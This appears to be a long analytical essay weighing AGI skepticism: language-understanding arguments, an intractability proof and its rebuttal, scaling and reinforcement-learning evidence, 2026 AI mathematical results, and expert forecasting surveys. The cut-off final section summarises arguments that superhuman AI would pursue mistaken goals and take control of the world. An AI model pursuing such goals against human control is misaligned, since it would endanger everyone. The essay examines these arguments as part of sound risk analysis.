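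"Climbing towards NLU" argues that an octopus, O, that had learned English only from intercepted messages could not tell a person, A, how to fight off a bear with sticks. This is the weak point of the argument, because O can't pick out a stick but A can. O only has to send words that A can use to make a weapon. Whether it can depends on how much of the world's structure shows up in text, and quite a lot does. Someone who had only a table of the distances between a hundred unnamed towns could draw an accurate map of them (or its mirror image) without knowing where on Earth they were. The map wouldn't help them find the first town, but anyone who already knew where two or three of the towns were could use it to find the rest.

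Bender and Koller answer that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would follow if memorizing were the only way to reply, but someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers they have never seen. Bender and Koller also mention models that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each. They concede that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest as an alternative that accurate translation does not require understanding. If they can explain success that way, it is hard to say what performance would count as evidence against their conclusion.

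#### What the argument leaves out

Even if the argument is sound, it covers less than people often suppose. Bender and Koller say that it does not apply to systems trained on more than form, such as text paired with photographs, and that large language models may well become important components of a system that does understand. So this is the weak version of the method claim, which says that scaling must be combined with something else.

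Bender and Koller's second thought experiment shows what kind of help could let a model learn meaning. A developer trains a language model on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever running them, and then asks it to execute one. They call this test deliberately ridiculous. The meaning of a program is the relation between its inputs and outputs, and the training data contains no outputs. Colleagues objected that GitHub is full of unit tests, short programs that specify what output other code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests if the developer had equipped it to interpret them, but said that this would be "partial grounding in addition to the form".

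Developers now provide far more grounding of this kind. They have a model write a program, then run the program and reward the model if the output is correct. By Bender and Koller's definitions, this trains the model on the relation between a program and what it does. Their argument therefore does not apply to such a model's understanding of code, although it may still apply to the model's knowledge of physical objects such as coconuts.

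### A proof that learning is intractable

The other argument from principle allows more kinds of data and reaches a stronger conclusion. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors, presents a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". It concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

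"Intractable" is a technical term meaning that the computing needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could keep up.

Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under idealized conditions, so that if the task is too hard for her it should be too hard for any real company. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of data, $\mathcal{D}$. Each example pairs a situation with what a human did in it. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$ no longer than some limit $K$, such that

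$$p_A \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

- $p_A$ is the probability that the program responds in a human-like way to a situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
- $c$ is the chance that a random choice of behavior would happen to be human-like, which is the number of human-like behaviors divided by the number of possible ones.
- $n$ is the size of the situation's description.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program must beat that chance. It may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $1/n$ or $1/n^2$.

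Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time. With $n = 100$ and a margin of $1/n$, her program needs to succeed only 2 percent of the time. Her method can sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as its success rate does not shrink too fast as $n$ grows. The Ingenia Theorem states that the task is still intractable, given the standard assumption that a large class of notoriously hard problems has no efficient solution.

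The proof shows that anyone who could do Dr. Ingenia's job could also do something that computer scientists already know to be intractable:

1. Take a source of data in which each item is a string of bits with a label, 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Deciding which of these is true is the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and it is intractable.
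2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a practical method for AI-by-Learning.
3. Run her method on the labeled strings. If a perfect program exists, the method will find one that beats chance. If none exists, it will find nothing.
4. Test whatever it finds on fresh strings, and the answer to Perfect-vs-Chance follows. Since no practical method can provide that answer, Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects to the third step. Guerzhoy points out that Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behavior, and the labeled strings are not human behavior. They can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns made by scrambling functions from cryptography, which are designed so that nobody can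 work backward from their outputs. A method could learn how people talk and play chess and still fail completely on these patterns.

If van Rooij and colleagues mean that the method must work on any data at all, their proof is valid, but it establishes only that some patterns are unlearnable, which Leslie Valiant's work had made familiar by 1984. Guerzhoy adds that the mathematics does not refer to humans. If you replace "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, the same proof shows that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

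The gap resembles the one in the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all possible worlds. The Ingenia Theorem concerns the worst possible source of data, and human behavior is presumably far from the worst.

The proof might be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behavior must include unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, and people who execute long algorithms write down the steps, which makes the algorithms easier to learn if the data includes the notes. If the data leaves out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody can learn to predict the result, but that tells us little about intelligence. He does not claim that learning human-like behavior is tractable, only that nobody has proved it intractable, and his objection seems decisive on that point.

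Even a repaired proof would have another limit. Intractability concerns how much more computation is needed as problems get larger, so it does not rule out good results at any particular size, including the size of the problems people face.

### What LeCun, Marcus and Chollet expected

Most skeptics of scaling point to what current systems get wrong and argue, without offering a proof, that more of the same training won't fix it.

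In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun attributes a teenager's ability to learn to drive in about 20 hours to a "world model", an internal ability to predict what will happen next and what one's own actions would change. He thinks that systems which produce text one word at a time lack this, and that developers should instead train machines to predict the physical world, largely by observing it. This is the strong version of the method claim, since it calls for a different foundation. Some robotics specialists would go further. The chapter on embodied AI in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) states that a system cannot learn how to act by passively watching video any more than by reading.

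Marcus is mainly concerned with reliability. Bender and Koller quote him telling the *New York Times* in 2018 that the systems of the day were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose". He has said ever since that neural networks make confident errors, especially on cases unlike their training data, and that better next-word prediction does not guarantee better comprehension. He proposes combining them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules.

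Chollet thinks that scaling improves skill at whatever the training data covers, without making systems much more efficient at learning new skills. For years, results on his own test, ARC-AGI, supported this view. In December 2024 he noted that four years of scaling had raised the best ordinary language models' scores only from 0 percent, with GPT-3, to 5 percent, with GPT-4o. But he was writing because a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had just scored about 76 percent.

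In the survey that accompanied the AAAI report, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 participants, 67 percent were from academia and 19 percent worked for companies, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fifty-three percent were from North America.

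The figure is less solid than it sounds for three reasons. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 percent of them, about 150 people, chose embodied AI, so the 76 percent may also come from far fewer than 475 people. "AGI" probably meant different things to different respondents. And the question was about current approaches in general, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as one about "the scaling up of large language models". People who worked on robots or game-playing programs may have had their own methods in mind.

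### "Current methods" no longer means what it did

In 2020, language models were produced by pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict the next word over a huge body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes three parts of current systems. Pretraining still gives the model its knowledge. Post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The harness is ordinary software that lets the model apply what it knows by running programs, searching files or dividing a job among many copies of itself.

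Researchers can now measure how much reinforcement learning contributes. In December 2026 Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, compared several OpenAI models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage. His figures, which include scores from a general index of capability, appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), and in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

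| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | the baseline | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3's | 137 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though it predicts text hardly any better, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. On Chollet's puzzles, GPT-4o scored 5 percent and o3 scored 76 percent.

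Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed them to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist has since suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up just once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The simplest explanation is that each had begun large-scale reinforcement learning.

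Raw computing power may also matter less than "scaling" suggests. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate the figure.

A critic who said in 2020 that bigger text predictors would never be enough was arguably right, since OpenAI and Anthropic themselves came to rely on other methods as well. But the critic was wrong if they concluded that AI would therefore stall. The weak version of the method claim always allowed for a new idea, and developers had found a very productive one by 2024. The strong version, which says the foundation must be replaced, is harder to defend, because developers added reinforcement learning and harnesses to that same foundation.

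Unlike the critics of 2020, the AAAI respondents answered their survey after OpenAI had released o1 in 2024. They may well have counted reinforcement learning on language models among "current approaches", so the record of 2026 is a fair test of what they said.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the answer in 88 hours, and that a computer had checked the proof. The proof shows that the flow can break down under a smooth outside force. On November 20 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy help from AI, that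 it can do so with no outside force. Terence Tao noted that this proof also has a computer-checkable version.

How much of the first proof came from the machines is in dispute. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. But more examples have followed in mathematics. In early December OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to a headline in the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The conjecture was that any four-dimensional shape that can be stretched into a sphere can also be turned into one smoothly, without creases.

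These results weaken the idea that language models only recombine what is in their training data, because nobody had written these proofs down before. They show little about LeCun's objection, which concerns the physical world. Bender and Koller could also reply that their octopus would do best at mathematics, since the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on what its author knows about ropes and bears.

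A model can be unreliable and still produce reliable results if something else checks its work. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents independently has one chance in 1,000 of finding a correct proof. Any one agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 99.995 percent. A proof checker can then pick out a correct proof with little computation. The checker is the kind of symbolic software that Marcus wanted people to combine with neural networks, so he can fairly say that his remedy worked, but not that the errors kept these systems from doing difficult intellectual work.

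For Chollet, the amount of work behind a result matters. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, about a century of continuous work on one problem. That total doesn't directly measure how efficiently they learn, but it is compatible with his view that a system can become very skilled without learning efficiently.

### Pretraining has not stalled either

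From about 2024, many skeptics also argued that the original kind of scaling was running out. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of his company's models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as writing that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety standards outweighed the concern.

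In Raschka's example, the text "I really like" is followed by the word "chocolate". The model's score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to it, so a probability of 50 percent gives 0.69 and 25 percent gives 1.39. The average score over a long text is the loss, also called log-perplexity.

In an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) examined the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next word rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent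 a year in the second. The 7.1 ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines, and Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten.

That counts against the claim that pretraining had hit a wall, but it doesn't show that more data and computing power were responsible. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten again. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, and it fell steadily in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll, which reports this comparison, adds that the two companies used different test data, so the levels of their losses can't be compared directly.

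The curve also plots progress against dates, but a test of scaling would need computing power on the horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see that chart, because only it would show how much improvement each increase in computing power brings. He notes that developers are still working out how much code to include in the training mix. A larger share of code would presumably lower the loss on OpenAI's code whether or not the model got better at anything else.

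The general indexes of capability show no matching jump in early 2026. In a December 5 note that Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers offered what they call only a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use extra output, the long working they produce before answering. A lab that improves this use will raise its test scores with little change in the loss, and a lab that lowers the loss may not raise its scores as much as expected. If they are right, better text prediction and better use of it are partly separate sources of progress, and developers were drawing on both in 2026.

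### What still counts for the skeptics

The chapter on embodied AI in the AAAI report says that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. It attributes this partly to the fact that people seldom write down mundane things everyone knows, such as how hard to grip a paper cup. According to the chapter, a machine can learn these things only by interacting with the world. Of the respondents who took that topic, 75 percent agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, though AAAI warns that these respondents chose the topic themselves.

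But the same chapter supports only the weak version of the method claim. It says that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks, and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied agents that match people. It also mentions ongoing work on using language models to write plans for robots. How much this matters also depends on the definition of AGI, since some definitions leave out physical tasks, while OpenAI's counts paid work, much of which is physical.

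Even in the kinds of work they already do, current models lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training ends. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. If a user spends Monday teaching the model the quirks of an accounting system, the lesson is gone on Tuesday unless other software saved notes and feeds them back in. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls, but less well for a skill that takes months of practice and that nobody can put into words. However, developers now release new models every few months, and they could train each one on records of how people used the last. If that worked, it would be a slow, centralized way of learning on the job, and it would somewhat weaken Chollet's objection.

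The best evidence for the skeptics comes from tasks that software cannot grade. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it has improved coding and mathematics most because software can check whether a program works or a proof is valid. Choosing a new research direction provides no such signal, or provides one only years later. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who accept that AI is transformative, also see a widening gap between the two kinds of task.

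In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurement of the length of tasks that AI can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's original study, from March 2025, found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and on some capabilities the exponential growth continued. But METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of its own staff's job, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

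This result is serious because designing a good test is closer to researchers' daily work than answering someone else's question. But it covers a handful of tasks in late 2026, and people have proposed limits like this before. The obvious way for developers to overcome this one is to have people grade open-ended work and train models on the grades, but expert graders are slow and expensive. A cheaper way is to let one model grade another. METR also tested something close to this by asking models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

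## The claim that AGI is far off

People who think AGI needs an invention nobody has made yet usually expect it to take a long time. Surveys of researchers seem to support them, with dates in the 2040s, the 2050s and, in one case, the next century, but these dates depend on how the event is described. In one survey, a small change in the description moved the date by about seventy years.

### One survey, two dates

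*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that is already dated, since it took place in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 15 percent of those contacted took part. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each participant a random selection of questions. Two questions in the full set described nearly the same milestone.

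- Every task: when will "unaided machines" be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? The 1,714 answers, taken together, gave an even chance by 2047.
- Every occupation: when will machines be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? The 774 answers gave an even chance by 2116.

Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and both excluded work such as jury service, where it matters that a human does it.

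The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Yet the forecast for occupations was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and they write that they do not know what accounts for it. They told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before asking the other group about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, sales staff and AI researchers, which may have brought the difficulties of automation to mind. Perhaps the word "occupations" also made people think of physical work, or of employers who would have to buy the machines.

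The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the participants named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance, and half gave the probability for a fixed year, such as ten years ahead. The journal version that Grace and colleagues published in 2025 adds an estimate based on how far participants thought their own area of AI had come toward human level.

| Question | Years until an even chance | Date |
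|---|---|---|
| Every task, participants name the year | 17 | 2040 |
| Every task, participants give the probability | 34 | 2057 |
| Every task, both groups combined | 24 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both groups combined | 93 | 2116 |
| Human level in the participant's own area, projected from past progress | 19 | 2042 |

An enthusiast could quote 2040 from the survey and a skeptic 2116, and both would be accurate. The answers also changed abruptly. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months.

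### The forecasts of 2026

Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Computer scientists are a minority of the experts, making up 63 of the 277 in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Another 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

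The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives the panel's latest dates for AGI, from answers collected in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

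Those dates are easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent, so the overall chances are lower:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance (multiplied by 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Multiplying one median by another is rough, but it puts the experts' even-chance date somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

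The event being forecast is also not entirely clear. The institute asked when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which may happen later than AGI itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* similarly criticizes an earlier question for asking what share of future panelists would choose an answer, when the aim was to learn how likely the outcome was. A footnote to the 2026 results describes a harder milestone, beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

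As worded, the LEAP milestone is much easier than Grace's "every task". It leaves out physical work, lets the system fall short on a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost more than a person. Yet the LEAP panelists' date is three years later, even though they had seen two and a half more years of progress. Perhaps think-tank staff are more cautious than AI researchers, but neither group's date seems closely tied to the wording of its milestone.

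Company heads and investors give much earlier dates, and usually define AGI less precisely. Hunt (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* that the head of Google DeepMind shortened his estimate in October from 3–5 years to 2–3. The same month, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could judge that prediction right or wrong, since it comes with no definition of AGI. Benaich does grade his predictions each year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

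In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast a narrower, observable event. Their "Automated Coder" arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

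### Arguments for a long wait

Skeptics who expect a long wait mainly argue that AI still lacks something essential, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They say somebody must first have the idea for it, and then thousands of people must develop it. Even if the idea appeared tomorrow, they think going from an obscure paper to AGI in seven years would be extraordinary.

Something fairly close to that has happened, though. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, when few people took the approach seriously. Seven years later, a Google language model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Skeptics can fairly answer that this was a lot of progress but still not AGI. But the argument from missing ideas has another weakness, because nobody can predict when an invention will come without already knowing most of what it is. This uncertainty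 should widen a forecaster's range of dates at both ends, but skeptics tend to use it only to make the date later.

The other reason skeptics think AGI is far off is that past predictions about AI have often been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years, but hospitals still need them.

Self-driving cars are the best example, because driving is a routine skill that most adults learn. Executives promised them for years, and some companies, such as Cruise, have given up. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that the cars were still nowhere near finished. He pointed out that there were few of them and that remote staff helped when they got into difficulty. Defenders of the technology cite Waymo's published crash data, which show that its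 cars are much safer than human drivers. Skeptics reply that safety is only part of competence, since a parked car is also safe, and that companies choose where their cars may go.

The delay shows how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable product when any mistake may kill somebody and nobody can check the machine's decisions in advance. This should also apply to much of medicine and law, but it applies poorly to software and mathematics, where a checker can reject failures before anyone relies on them. The delay also matters little for LEAP's milestone, which excludes physical work.

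### Arguments for a short one

The obvious argument against this claim is recent progress, including the mathematical proofs of 2026. The more careful version extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

In May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80 percent success. Kokotajlo assumes that the length of task models can complete doubles every four months, and that an Automated Coder must manage tasks a year long. If a working year has 2,000 hours, the length must grow about 645-fold. That takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, which gives a date of mid-2029. Kokotajlo's earlier doubling time of 5.5 months moves the date to August 2030, and adding the earlier requirement of three-year tasks moves it to spring 2031. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is earlier than any of these, presumably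 because he assumes that the doublings will speed up.

The usual reason given for expecting a speedup is that AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that this leads to a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

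People who accept the 26 percent can still disagree about the loop. If AI did its share of the research instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, a share of 26 percent would make research 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A tenfold speedup would need a share of 90 percent, and a hundredfold one 99 percent. The strength of the loop therefore depends mostly on the last tenth of the work. The loop stays modest if that tenth includes experiments that need scarce computing power or judgments that only people can make, but not if AI can do that work too.

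*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows forecasters who have published several dates for AGI. Their dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. Nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Skeptics sometimes describe these forecasters as a closed circle whose members encourage one another to name ever earlier dates. The forecasters do read the same news and one another's posts, so their agreement is worth less than it seems, but the shift to later dates in 2025 shows that they don't only push one another toward earlier ones.

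### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are skeptical of many claims for AI, think it is a mistake to argue about when AGI will arrive. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapon. The explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bomb had immediate effects on the war and on world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AGI's arrival will not be obvious and that its effects will not be immediate.

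Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize, and governments had to write laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for the same reasons, so that crossing any particular threshold of ability would cause no sudden jump in output or unemployment.

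They also argue that nobody could identify the threshold on the day. Definitions of AGI refer to a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behavior in tests, and they find a fault in each kind:

- Effects depend on more than the system. An AI cannot outperform medical researchers if society won't let it run large experiments on people, however clever it is. A definition like OpenAI's, based on economically valuable work, therefore describes the state of the world.
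- Inner workings are hard to observe, and a system can pass a behavioral test without having them.
- Test scores are easy to check, but developers can raise them without making anything useful.

So they conclude that people will be able to say only in retrospect that AGI was built. OpenAI's announcement of the "AGI era" in September 2026 went much as they would have predicted. Other researchers disputed it, and there was no agreed way to settle the matter.

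The argument is strongest for the economy as a whole and weaker where a result needs little diffusion. A proof is valid and a stolen password works without any company having to reorganize first. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they could be wrong about AI improving itself. If self-improvement sped up without limit, they write, there could be "some discontinuities in impact", and they want early warning systems for these. But they note that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, which could take off long before or long after AGI arrives.

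According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his mind. In November 2026 he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still held that human and organizational change would determine how fast its effects were felt.

### How past predictions turned out

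"AGI by 2025" is hard to grade for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give. In the spring of 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it in OpenAI's o3 model. By that standard the prediction came true. The more definite forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 did not. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) attributes that forecast to Elon Musk, and counts four of its five settled forecasts as misses. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are the most likely to overestimate progress, while less prominent forecasts have tended to underestimate it.

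| Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | Missed for code in general; true of Anthropic's own code by September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind is close to solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI solved one after 20 months |
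| Grace's researchers, October 2023 | An even chance that AI could solve such a problem by 2050 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| President of the Clay Institute, which offers the prizes, June 2025 | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about them | OpenAI solved one 15 months later |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | A 10 percent chance that AI solves one, or substantially helps, by 2027 | OpenAI solved one within a year |

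The LEAP experts weren't necessarily wrong, because events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. But their reasons now look weaker than their forecast. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that current models fundamentally could not do this, or that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years.

The prediction that progress would stall has also done badly. Some skeptics wrote in 2025 that AI would not quickly get better at acting as an agent, because developers had no set of examples comparable to internet text. In April and May 2026 the LEAP experts, who did expect progress, predicted that the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent success would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

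In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. He writes that anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18 would have done well. Todd has long argued that AGI may come soon, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also judged his own 2025 projections too slow.

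If Todd is right, skeptics who cite the executives' missed deadlines have a good argument for stretching their current forecasts, perhaps threefold. That would turn Hassabis's two to three years into six to nine, still well short of decades. But a correction that worked for promises about next year's products may not work for AGI, which nobody has built.

### Why "far off" is not "safe"

Even if the long forecasts are right, whether there is time to spare depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a necessary safeguard takes 13 years to build. If work starts at the end of 2026, the safeguard will be ready in 2039, and by the LEAP experts' figures there is a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives first. If work starts in 2037, it will be ready in 2050, and the chance rises to 40 percent.

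Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because laws, training and institutions change slowly. Protective laws and competent regulators would also take time to develop, so anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to start on them early. The alternative is to delay the technology. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

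Some of the dangers of AI don't depend on AGI. In NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction, yet worries that people will hand over so much of their thinking to machines that little room remains for human excellence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel saw a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70 percent. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 was only about 40 percent. If those two expert medians described one person's beliefs, that person would see at least a 22 percent chance of such a disaster before anybody had built AGI.

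## The claim that highly capable harmful systems are impossible

Almost nobody claims that AI is harmless. Few people claim that AI systems capable of catastrophic harm are impossible, and several well-known AGI skeptics flatly reject that claim. Most of those who play down the danger think that such systems could exist but that people would manage them. How plausible each position is depends on which part of the safety advocates' argument it denies.

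### The safety argument without the word "AGI"

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces the argument back at least to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. A recent version is *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop improving when it reaches the human level. They note that Go programs took about a year to progress from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They think that AI well beyond human ability is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that building it would then be lethal.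 They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like current methods.

MIRI's version relies on the idea of superintelligence, which some skeptics consider incoherent. But the argument works without it:

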